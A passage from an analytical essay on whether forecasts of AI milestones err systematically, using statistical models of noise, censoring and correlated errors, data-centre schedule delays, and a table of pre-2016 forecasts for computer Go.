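A researcher might privately expect rapid progress but publish a later date to avoid looking naive. This is hard to test from forecasters' written reasons, because few people would admit to it. A better test would be to compare anonymous and signed forecasts from the same people.

The evidence that social pressure lowers forecasts is weak. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra recalls that several people she respected had told her that her January forecasts were probably somewhat too high. She published them anyway, and her critics may simply have disagreed. A reader of her 2023 post pointed out that experts in the 2022 tournament began with much higher forecasts of spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered them after discussion. The experts may have been responding to social pressure, but they could equally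 have been persuaded.

There are also reasons to doubt that reputation matters much. Superforecasters generally have no AI career to protect, yet they underestimated AI progress by more than the tournament's experts did. AI research also attracts enthusiasts, which pushes researchers' forecasts toward earlier dates. AI Impacts discusses this selection effect in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

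### Surprises are easier to remember

One objection to this view is that people remember the forecasts that AI beat and forget the rest. The contests and surveys in Cotra's review are less open to this objection because they used questions written in advance.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a small example. She listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI systems had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which was one of the tasks she had listed. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games were somewhat ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than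 she had predicted.

A list written in advance can still be biased. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A list with a different mix of tasks can give a different result. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions from an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no evidence of bias in either direction.

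### Whether forecasters should learn

If people underestimate AI out of habit, their forecasts should improve once they see their errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers' benchmark forecasts did improve in the second year of one forecasting experiment, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions. In a December 2024 survey, she forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence she reported that almost all of these forecasts had been too high. Her revenue forecast was much too low. The wider group of respondents came close on most of the benchmarks. Within weeks of publishing her next set of forecasts, Cotra found that she had underestimated AI's software skills again.

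Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores provide the quick feedback that forecasts of human-level AI lack, but a correction learned in one period can be wrong for the next. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that companies have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs will reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. After that, annual growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years instead of 4.3, and a forecaster who had learned to expect fivefold growth would predict capabilities too early.

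## The view that the errors are large but have no direction

AI forecasters could be wrong by decades without tending to be wrong in one direction. Simon's date for computer chess was 30 years too early, and Levy's date for Go was about 19 years too late. On this view, both are ordinary errors in a field where nobody can date events precisely, and a milestone should come before its median forecast about as often as after it.

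AI Impacts notes that predictions of human-level AI differ by about a century, so many of them must be far off whatever happens. But a spread this wide could occur with or without a bias.

Forecasters can correct a consistent bias by moving their dates, but if the errors have no direction, the best response is to keep the same median and give a wider range of dates around it. Muehlhauser studied past predictions partly to find out whether people should adjust their own views to correct for patterns in those predictions.

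### Telling bias from noise

A convenient measure of error is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. A ratio of 0.5 means the milestone took half as long as forecast. Forecasts are biased if the median ratio differs from 1. Noise is the spread of the ratios around their median.

A lognormal distribution is a simple model of noise without bias. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast time follows a bell curve. If the median ratio is 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) is also 1, half of all milestones arrive early and half late, and about two-thirds take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as forecast.

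The value of σ is assumed, but it is realistic for some software work. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, proposed the lognormal model and compared it with real estimates. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1, and the average was 1.81. *Task estimation*, a blog post, reports that a lognormal with σ = 1 closely matched developers' task times at an unnamed company, though the data are private. Forecasts of AI capabilities decades ahead may have a larger spread than these schedule forecasts.

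The model could also explain Hofstadter's law without any bias in the individual estimates. Bernhardsson calculates that three consecutive tasks, each with a median of one week and σ = 1, have a median total of 3.98 weeks. A team that adds up its three estimates and promises the work in three weeks will usually be late, even though each estimate was as likely to be too long as too short. The same could happen to someone who forecasts an AI capability by adding up the estimated waits for several inventions that must come in sequence.

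A few cases are not enough to distinguish bias from noise this large. With σ = 1, an estimate of the typical ratio from three independent milestones is uncertain by a factor of about 3 in either direction at the 95% level, compared with about 1.4 for 30 milestones. Go, protein structure and fluent text would therefore be too few to reveal a moderate bias even if someone had picked them at random.

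### How unbiased forecasts produce famous surprises

Suppose a group of experts gives each of 30 milestones a median wait of ten years, and the actual waits follow the model. About seven of the milestones (24%) would arrive in under five years, and about seven others would take more than 20.

A hypothetical writer in 2010 lists AI's most surprising successes, choosing the seven milestones that arrived before 2005 because these have happened and people remember them. All seven arrived earlier than forecast. The seven slowest milestones will not arrive until after 2020, and in 2010 nobody can tell them apart from milestones that will be a year late. If early and late arrivals are equally likely, seven milestones chosen without regard to when they arrived have a 1 in 128 chance of all being early. That calculation doesn't apply to the writer's list, which includes only the earliest arrivals,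 so the list isn't strong evidence of bias.

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a selection problem of this kind. Its author started with a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI about challenges on which AI had recently made great progress, and looked up what the site's users had predicted. The strategy video game StarCraft was a clear surprise and image generation a partial one, but protein folding, poker and a language test called the Winograd schemas were not surprises. The author also checked some other challenges. Programming had arrived early, but AI had still not met the site's criteria for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* two and a half years after the predicted date. The author acknowledges not having counted such late cases systematically.

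### Milestones that have not happened yet

Counting too soon can give a misleading result even when the list of milestones is complete and was drawn up in advance. Six years after a survey, any milestone with a ten-year median that has been reached is early. In the model, about 30% of milestones arrive within six-tenths of the forecast time, so of 30 milestones with ten-year medians, nine would have been reached by then. The tally would be nine early and none late.

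The tally would look similar if milestones typically took twice as long as forecast. About three of the 30 would have happened after six years, and all three would still be early. Since the errors have the same direction in both cases, the evidence of bias is in the number of milestones that have happened.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Explaining an AI's choice of moves in a computer game was forecast for 2026 and happened in 2022. Composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 was also forecast for 2026 and had not happened when the table was published. Because Asterisk published the table before 2026, a milestone forecast for that year could be early or not yet reached, but it could not yet be late.

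The problem is worse when a list contains only events that have happened, because then nobody knows how many are missing. Statisticians call this right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in the data only if they died in less than five days, while someone who fell ill on 20 March could have lived for up to 16 days. The average time from symptoms to death therefore looks too short, and it looks shorter for people who fell ill later, even if the disease has not changed.

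AI forecasts can produce the same false trend. Among milestones reached by 2026, those from a 2016 survey can have taken up to ten years, and those from a 2022 survey at most four. Someone who compares only these milestones may conclude that AI milestones have started to arrive earlier than forecast, when those in the later survey have had less time to arrive late.

The remedy is to choose a date and compare the number of milestones that happened by then with the number forecasters expected, which is the sum of their forecast probabilities. If forecasters gave each of 30 milestones a 30% chance of happening within six years, they expected nine. If the milestones were independent, the count would typically vary by about 2.5 either way. Eleven arrivals would be unremarkable, but 15 would suggest that milestones were coming early, and three that they were coming late. This comparison includes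 milestones that have not happened, because their probabilities are part of the expected number.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has a more general version called the one-sample log-rank test. Medical researchers use it to compare patients in a trial without a control group against a reference survival curve. *Two-stage optimal designs with survival endpoint when the follow-up time is restricted* gives the test statistic as (O − E)/√E, where O is the observed number of events and E is the expected number. For AI milestones, E would be the sum of each milestone's accumulated forecast risk of arriving, from the date of the forecast until the milestone arrived or the study ended. A large positive result would mean that milestones were arriving earlier than forecast.

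### Milestones with shared causes

The sign test is the simplest test for a direction. It counts how many milestones arrived early and ignores the size of the errors. Suppose all 12 milestones in a set of forecasts have been resolved, and 10 arrived early. If each milestone was equally likely to arrive early or late, independently of the others, the chance of 10 or more arriving early would be (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or about 0.02. Many researchers would treat that as evidence of bias.

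But suppose eight of the 12 milestones depended on large language models, two on programs that learn games by playing against themselves, and two on better robots, and that only robotics advanced more slowly than expected while the other two advanced faster. If all the milestones in a group come early or late together, there are only three independent results, and two of them are early. If early and late are equally likely, the chance of at least two early results out of three is 0.5. The chance of all three being early is 0.125, so no outcome could have provided strong evidence of a bias.

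Economists have a similar problem when only a few regions adopt a policy. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains that a related two-sided test, which reverses the signs of the estimated effects, needs at least six independent units to reach the usual 5% significance level. With five units, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all five effects have the same sign.

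Forecast errors for real milestones are seldom perfectly correlated, but even a modest correlation can remove most of the evidence they provide. If every pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. Twelve errors with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore about as informative as 2.8 independent ones.

Forecasters' errors can also be correlated with each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions with known answers to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Although different companies developed the models, the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. With correlations this high, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Likewise, if a thousand researchers all expect a milestone later than it arrives, a tally that records a thousand early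 arrivals counts the same event a thousand times.

### Where outcomes fall in the forecast range

A sign test uses only the median, but many forecasters give a range of dates. In 2015, the forecaster in the earlier example gave a program a 10% chance of passing an exam by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2025. Suppose a program passes in 2020. If the probability rose steadily between 2018 and 2025, the forecaster had given about a 21% chance of success by 2020, so the outcome falls at the 21st percentile of the forecast.

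Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentiles should be spread evenly. About 10% of events should happen by the date with a 10% forecast probability, about 20% by the date with a 20% probability, and so on. Departures from an even spread can reveal different kinds of error.

| Where the outcomes fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Evenly across the range | The forecasts are calibrated |
| Mostly below the 50th percentile | Events come earlier than forecast |
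| Mostly above the 50th percentile | Events come later than forecast |
| Crowded at both ends | The ranges are too narrow |
| Crowded in the middle | The ranges are too wide |

If AI forecasts are noisy but unbiased, outcomes should either be spread evenly across the forecasters' probability distributions or crowd equally at both ends. An even spread would mean that forecasters know how uncertain they are, while crowding at both ends would mean that they underestimate their uncertainty.

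*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) applies this test to predictions of how long cancer patients will live. In one illustration, four patients died at about the 15th, 40th, 70th and 87th percentiles of their individual forecasts, one in each quarter of the range. Percentiles put patients with very different prospects on the same scale, and could do the same for an AI milestone forecast for next year and one forecast for 2060.

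Censoring affects this test too. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) points out that the shares in the ten groups no longer add up to 100% if some events have not happened. The usual correction divides each of those events among the groups where it could still fall. For example, a milestone that has not happened by the 30th percentile of its forecast would be spread over the remaining 70% of the range.

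Small samples can easily miss a bias. If 60% of milestones arrive earlier than forecast, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level on 69 independent forecasts would detect the bias only about 30% of the time. Accuracy scores are also noisy. Metaculus simulated the outcomes of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, assuming its users' forecasts were perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the users' Brier score was worse than their actual score of 0.207, so the actual score was compatible with perfect calibration.

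### Whose forecast counts

The same event can be early, late or on time depending on which forecast it is compared with. Deep Blue's win was late by Simon's forecast, early by Levy's 1973 view and on time by Levy's later prediction. Someone who picks the forecast after the event can therefore often choose whether the event counts as early or late.

Forecasters also learn as an event approaches. Shortly before the program AlphaStar beat a StarCraft professional in January 2019, Metaculus users expected the win in six months. Before the competition began, they had expected it in 18 months. Metaculus asked about protein folding so late that AlphaFold's success was no longer much of a surprise, though it might have greatly surprised people who had given a date ten years earlier.

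Forecasters may also mean different things by a date. AI Impacts notes that one may give the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. In the lognormal model, a forecaster with a median of ten years would give a 90% chance that the event happens within 36 years. If that forecaster answers "36 years" and a researcher treats it as a median, nine out of ten such events will appear to come early.

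Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts were often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy. When a researcher has to guess what a forecaster meant, that guess may determine whether the event counts as early.

A survey median avoids some of these choices, but it is an estimate, and another sample of experts would have given a somewhat different median. Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2022), in *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests*, studied the same problem in medical trials. Researchers find false differences too often when they treat the reference curve as exact, although it comes from a limited number of earlier patients. A fair test of AI forecasts should therefore fix the group of forecasters, the date of their forecasts and the meaning of their answers in advance, and allow for the uncertainty in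 the group's median.

### Biases that cancel out

The main objection to this view is that opposite biases can look like noise when pooled. Suppose language milestones typically take half as long as forecast and robotics milestones twice as long, with a σ of 0.72 within each subject. If half the forecasts concern each subject, the pooled ratios have a median of 1 and a σ of about 1, almost exactly as in the model with no bias. But about 83% of the language milestones come early, and the same share of the robotics milestones come late. A forecaster who knew this could do much better by shortening the language forecasts and lengthening the robotics forecasts than by widening every range.

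The percentile test can miss this too. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes an imaginary master forecaster who gives each task to one of three students at random. One student always predicts too high, another always predicts too low by the same amount, and the third gives ranges that are too wide. Every forecast is wrong in a predictable way, but when the forecasts are pooled, the outcomes fall almost evenly across the forecast percentiles.

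There is evidence that something like this has happened with AI. The Metaculus tournament forecasts showed no overall bias, but when Open Philanthropy (2023) divided the questions by subject, it found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. However, Open Philanthropy cautions that some of the non-benchmark measures had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

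Benchmark scores also sometimes fall short of forecasts. By the end of 2025, scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, were lower than many forecasters had expected. Epoch AI thought the arguments for a higher score had been sound and suggested that the shortfall might be due to chance.

Biases can cancel out across time as well as across subjects. If researchers in the 1960s expected AI too soon and researchers in the 2020s expected it too late, a collection of forecasts from both periods could contain equal numbers of early and late arrivals. The pooled errors would then show no overall direction, even though the errors in each period had one.

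Dividing the forecasts can also make biases appear by chance. If someone tests four independent subjects at the 5% level and none is biased, there is still a 19% chance that at least one will appear to be. Someone who tries many ways of dividing the same forecasts will probably find a group that leans one way by chance. The case for opposite biases is therefore stronger if there was a reason to expect them before anyone looked at the errors.

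## The view that schedules run late and capabilities arrive early for different reasons

Project schedules and capability forecasts are likely to err in opposite directions. A team finishes a plan only when it has finished every step, so the total time is the sum of the steps, and people who add up typical times for the steps will promise a date that is too early. A capability arrives as soon as any one of many attempts succeeds, so people who judge it by a single attempt will forecast a date that is too late. Both errors can occur even when every individual estimate is sound.

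### A schedule is a sum

Suppose a project has five sequential steps, each with a median time of one year. The planner adds up the medians and promises five years. This is too short because, as Bernhardsson puts it, "Means add, but medians do not." If the times follow the lognormal model with σ = 1, each step takes 1.65 years on average, because a step can finish only a little early but can run very late. The five steps therefore take 8.2 years on average. The median total is a little over seven years, and the team has only about a one in four chance of finishing within five.

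The overrun shrinks if the steps are more predictable. With σ = 0.5, the average total is 5.7 years. If a single problem stretches all five steps in the same proportion, instead of each step having its own cause of delay, the total is five times the length of one step. With the original σ, the average is still 8.2 years, but the median is exactly five, so half of such projects would finish on time.

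Many planners do add estimates this way. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, examined estimates from 44 software companies in Europe and Asia. Thirty-two added a single figure for each task, and only two had a sound method of adding. In his example, ten tasks will each most likely take 15 hours but take 20 on average. A company that adds the most likely figures will plan for 150 hours and has a 99% chance of needing more. Using the actual errors in 42 software projects, he calculated that this mistake alone would cause an average overrun of 42%, compared with 16% for 440 smaller tasks. These overruns are in hours of work, and finishing dates usually slip further. The planning fallacy would increase the overruns by shortening the estimates for individual steps.

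### A first capability is a minimum

Suppose one team is working towards a capability and has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 20 years. Its chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−t/20), which is 22% for five years, and its median wait is 13.9 years. If five such teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 1 − e^(−5×5/20), or 71%. The average wait for the first success is four years and the median is 2.8. A forecaster who knows about only one of the teams will typically give a date 11 years too late.

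Economists have long used this model for races to invent something. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms choose how much to spend. Each firm spends less as more rivals join, but the first success still comes earlier on average, as long as firms cut their spending only a little when a rival spends more.

The assumption of a constant chance of success is unrealistic, because it implies that a laboratory with ten years of work behind it is no closer to success than one that started today. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) instead uses a model in which past research raises the chance of success. It also describes older models in which a firm must complete several stages to win. In those models, each firm's total time is the sum of its stage times, and the firm with the shortest total wins.

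A capability can arrive early even when most teams run late, because it arrives when the fastest team finishes. Suppose five teams independently attempt the five-step project above, and each promises to finish in five years. Any one team has about a one in four chance of finishing on time and typically takes seven years. But the chance that at least one team finishes within five years is about 75%, and the fastest typically takes four years, one less than they all promised.

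Experiments with simple bets suggest that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between an even bet and a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, although they had only a 48% chance of winning. When the alternative was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, most chose the even bet, although the draws had a 52% chance. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to people anchoring on the chance of a single event, much as planners anchor on their first estimate. The same habit would lead people to underestimate the chance of a capability that needs only one success, so the errors about schedules and capabilities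 may share a psychological cause.

### When the attempts share an obstacle

The five attempts help so much because they are independent. Suppose instead that all the teams must wait an average of 15 years for something they all need, such as cheaper computers, and that each then needs an average of five years for its own work. A single attempt still takes 20 years on average. But with five attempts, the first success takes an average of 16 years rather than four, because having more teams shortens only the second stage. The chance of a success within five years falls from 71% to 23%.

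*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example by the economist Richard Nelson that has a similar limit. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs 20 more months of work; otherwise it needs 50 more. Developing two prototypes in parallel instead of one cuts the expected time from 58 months to 50.8 and the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million. With five, the expected time would be about 42 months. No number of prototypes can bring it below 40, because even a good design needs both 20-month periods of work.

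Simon's chess forecast allowed for any computer, built by anyone, but still missed its deadline by 30 years. A shared obstacle might explain the delay. All the chess programs of that period depended on the same slow machines, so having more teams may not have helped much. But this explanation relies on hindsight, because someone who held this section's view in 1957, without knowing about the obstacle, would have expected chess to arrive early.

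### Changing the method and adding money

A field can abandon a whole method if it proves too hard, while a team with a fixed specification can't drop a hard step. American officials initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and Scherer notes that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. Two of the other methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Even an accurate forecast of progress on centrifuges would have given a badly wrong date for the bomb.

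A capability can be likely even when each known route to it is unlikely to work. If each of 60 independent approaches has a 5% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that running several approaches at once makes most sense when the advance is large and nobody knows which approach is best. Both conditions hold for much of AI research.

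Rising investment shortens the wait further. If effort doubles every two years and the yearly chance of success rises in proportion, the median wait in the single-attempt example falls from 13.9 years to 5.1. A forecaster who assumed constant effort would put the median almost nine years too late.

Extra money can also delay schedules. When many companies build data centres at once, they compete for the same transformers, electricians and grid connections, so each project may wait longer. A boom could therefore bring capabilities forward while delaying the data centres that AI companies have promised.

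### Who makes the forecast

Schedule forecasts usually come from the people doing the work, who may want to impress customers or investors. Capability forecasts often come from outsiders, who may not know about every attempt. Levy said he was wrong about Go because he had not foreseen that Hassabis would take up the problem, so his forecast in effect left out a team.

This difference might produce opposite errors even without the effects of sums and minimums. In the planning experiments, students underestimated how long they would take, while observers forecasting the same schedules overestimated it.

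AI systems can also serve as outside forecasters. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested how well leading AI models could predict scientific advances. The models predicted that the advances would happen but consistently overestimated how long they would take. This fits the view that first achievements come earlier than outsiders expect, though censoring could explain part of the error. Their predicted dates also clustered on a few days, which suggests that the models were not estimating each wait carefully.

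### From a demonstration to reliable use

A first demonstration requires only one success. A system that manages a task in one try out of five has an 89% chance of managing it at least once in ten tries, and its developers can show the successful one. A customer needs it to work nearly every time, and even a system that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. This is one reason a company may demonstrate a driverless car years before it can sell rides in one.

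*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* divides the arrival of a capability into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely in products and work. Finally, it has measurable effects on things like productivity and jobs. AI researchers usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

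The gap between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. But software spreads much faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the forecasting survey for 2025 largely supports him, except for AI companies' revenue, which was almost double the median forecast. Revenue depends on people using AI, so at least this measure of use grew faster than expected.

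### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

The best current evidence about schedules in AI comes from data centres. Their developers announce opening dates, and outsiders can check progress from satellite images.

The figures for 2025 are the most useful because those completion dates have passed. The energy research firm Currence, which tracks 777 AI facilities and other large data centres, found that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date and that developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*).

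Developers had planned to open about 16 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. By July only about 5 gigawatts of it was under construction, although a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Currence expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports the same range from another firm, Sightline Climate, which counted 140 projects. Both firms also give the same total of 16 gigawatts, so their estimates may not be independent. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar range. Stephen Lezak, one of the researchers, describes some of the announced capacity as "bragawatts", meaning that it is boasting.

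Delays at individual sites can be large. Vantage Data Centers said that the first building of a 1.4-gigawatt complex for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, would be ready in the second half of 2026. Index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, reports that the satellite analysis company SynMax expected it in December 2027 at the earliest, at least a year late. SynMax expected another Texas site for OpenAI, in Abilene, to be on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax's wider analysis found that many American sites due in 2026 would probably be more than three months late. The companies denied this.

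The causes of data centre delays differ from site to site. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian trade report, says that Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI, could be one or two years late because of problems with its gas supply. Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026) attributes that delay to a dispute involving a utility. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) describes a shorter delay of weeks or months.

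These figures are weaker evidence of a lateness bias than they look. Most of the 2026 figures are predictions of delay made before the year was over. And if the announced dates were median forecasts, we would expect half of the capacity to be late even without a bias, and in 2025 the share was probably closer to a third. But an announced date is usually a promise, and customers expect companies to keep a promise more than half the time.

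Developers can build data centres faster than before and still finish late if they promised even faster construction. SynMax reports that the median time to bring a data centre online fell by five months in 2025.

The power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Many sites can be late without slowing this growth, because only one has to be finished to set a new record. Similarly, a capability arrives as soon as one of many attempts succeeds, whereas a schedule is for one particular project.

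### Capabilities that need several parts

One objection is that some capabilities need several parts that all work. A household robot needs good hands, good vision and the ability to plan, and progress on two of them won't make up for a lack of the third. Suppose a capability needs five parts, and researchers work on all of them at once, with an average wait of 20 years for each. The chance of having at least one part within five years is 71%, as before, but the chance of having all five is only 0.05%, and the average wait for the last is about 46 years. If five teams compete to make each part, the average wait for the last falls to about nine years, more than twice the four years in the original example.

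The time a capability takes to arrive may be the total time its parts take or the time the fastest attempt takes, depending on the task and on how many teams attempt it. This makes the view hard to refute, because its supporters can say after any late arrival that the capability needed several parts.

AI laboratories also plan capabilities as projects, with budgets and deadlines. When only one laboratory can do the work, its planned date may be close to the date when the capability first appears in any system.

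Competition can make even a planned project finish early. The Human Genome Project aimed to finish in 2005. According to Doraszelski, it moved its target to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics began a rival effort in 1998. Celera completed a draft of the genome in 2000, although a draft is easier to produce than a finished sequence.

Counting a capability as arrived when the first of several attempts succeeds causes no bias if forecasters allow for it. In the earlier example, someone who knows about all five attempts will correctly give a median of 2.8 years. The view therefore needs evidence that AI forecasters overlook other teams and methods, and there is little beyond the betting experiments and recollections such as Levy's.

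Forecasters can also avoid the mistake by extrapolating the best score of any AI system, since that already reflects the work of every team. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. It finds that extending the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated later progress only slightly.

### Predictions for scored forecasts

If this view is right, most schedule forecasts should be too early and most capability forecasts too late. A general lateness bias would make both kinds too early, and errors with no consistent direction would produce no difference between them.

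| What people forecast | Forecasts by the team doing the work | Forecasts by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| When the team will finish its plan | The team finishes late | Late if outsiders add up the steps, but early if they resemble the student observers |
| When any system will have a capability | Early if the team overlooks its rivals | Early |

If this view is right, capabilities that many teams pursue by different methods should arrive earliest relative to forecasts. Capabilities that need several parts should arrive later, and so should milestones whose resolution criteria require reliable or widespread use. To test this, researchers should sort the questions into these groups before looking at the results. They should also have the same people forecast both schedules and capabilities, so that differences between forecasters don't look like a difference between schedules and capabilities.

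Even if the view is wrong, schedules could appear to run late and capabilities to arrive early because of censoring, meaning that the errors of some forecasts aren't known yet. Most schedule forecasts are for the next year or two, so researchers can soon count the projects that ran late. Capability forecasts are often for decades ahead, so the only ones with known errors may be those whose milestones arrived early. Comparing the number of milestones reached by a fixed date with the number expected by then would avoid this problem.

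A fairly small set of forecasts should be enough to detect the difference if it is large. For example, if 65% of schedules finish late and 65% of capabilities arrive early, about 40 independent forecasts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent, so researchers would probably need many more.

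## Computer Go: what was forecast before 2016

People often cite AlphaGo as proof that AI milestones can arrive earlier than forecast, saying it beat the best human players about a decade before experts thought any program could. Several people had published dates beforehand, and some had explained their reasoning, so we can check how wrong they were and why.

### How programs got better at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains that a player can have more than 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 40 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the other stones. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers began to develop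 for Go around 2005, avoids judging positions. The program finishes the game many times with random moves, counts how often it wins, and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with two neural networks. The policy network suggested promising moves, so the program considered fewer of them, and the value network estimated who would win, so the program didn't need to look as far ahead. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from experts' games, until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The network then improved by playing against itself.

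AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind called the top player of the previous decade, 4–1 in Seoul. People later found odd strategies that beat very strong Go programs, but none of the forecasts had required a program to be free of such weaknesses.

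### The dated forecasts

In 1997, after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a New York Times reporter that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. His reason, according to a later article by the same reporter, reprinted in Deccan Herald, was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. In 2016 Hut admitted he had been "way off".

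Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, reported that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online game for betting on future events, that summer put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. This forecast has a probability, a deadline and a fairly clear event, and its Brier score is a respectable 0.16. If the players thought the chance was the same every year, their median date was in 2014, almost two years before AlphaGo.

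Levy put the date at about 2035 because he didn't see how programmers could extract strong Go players' knowledge. He explained in HuffPost UK that these players often can't say why one move is better than another. AlphaGo got around this by learning from the moves themselves.

In October 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of Deep Blue, argued in *Cracking Go*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years. In 2008 Robert Hearn, an AI researcher at Dartmouth College, calculated that a computer would take 32 years to match one strong professional, although his intuition suggested ten. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita projected from the trend in programs' playing strength that they would overtake humans in four years.

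Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, said in Alan Levinovitz's Wired article *The Mystery of Go* (2014) that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. Two months later Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on a strong program of their own, wrote that programs would eventually play as well as the best humans. They gave no date, so the error in their forecast cannot be measured.

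The table uses the win over Lee as the arrival date, and negative errors are early arrivals.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date forecast | Error in years | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 | −81 | 0.2 |
| Foresight Exchange players | 1997 | About 2014 | +2 | 1.1 |
| Levy | Repeated for years before 2016 | About 2035 | −19 | Unknown |
| Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | −1 | 0.8 |
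| Hearn, by calculation | 2008 | 2040 | −24 | 0.2 |
| Hearn, by intuition | 2008 | 2018 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2024 | −8 | 0.2 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | None | None | None |

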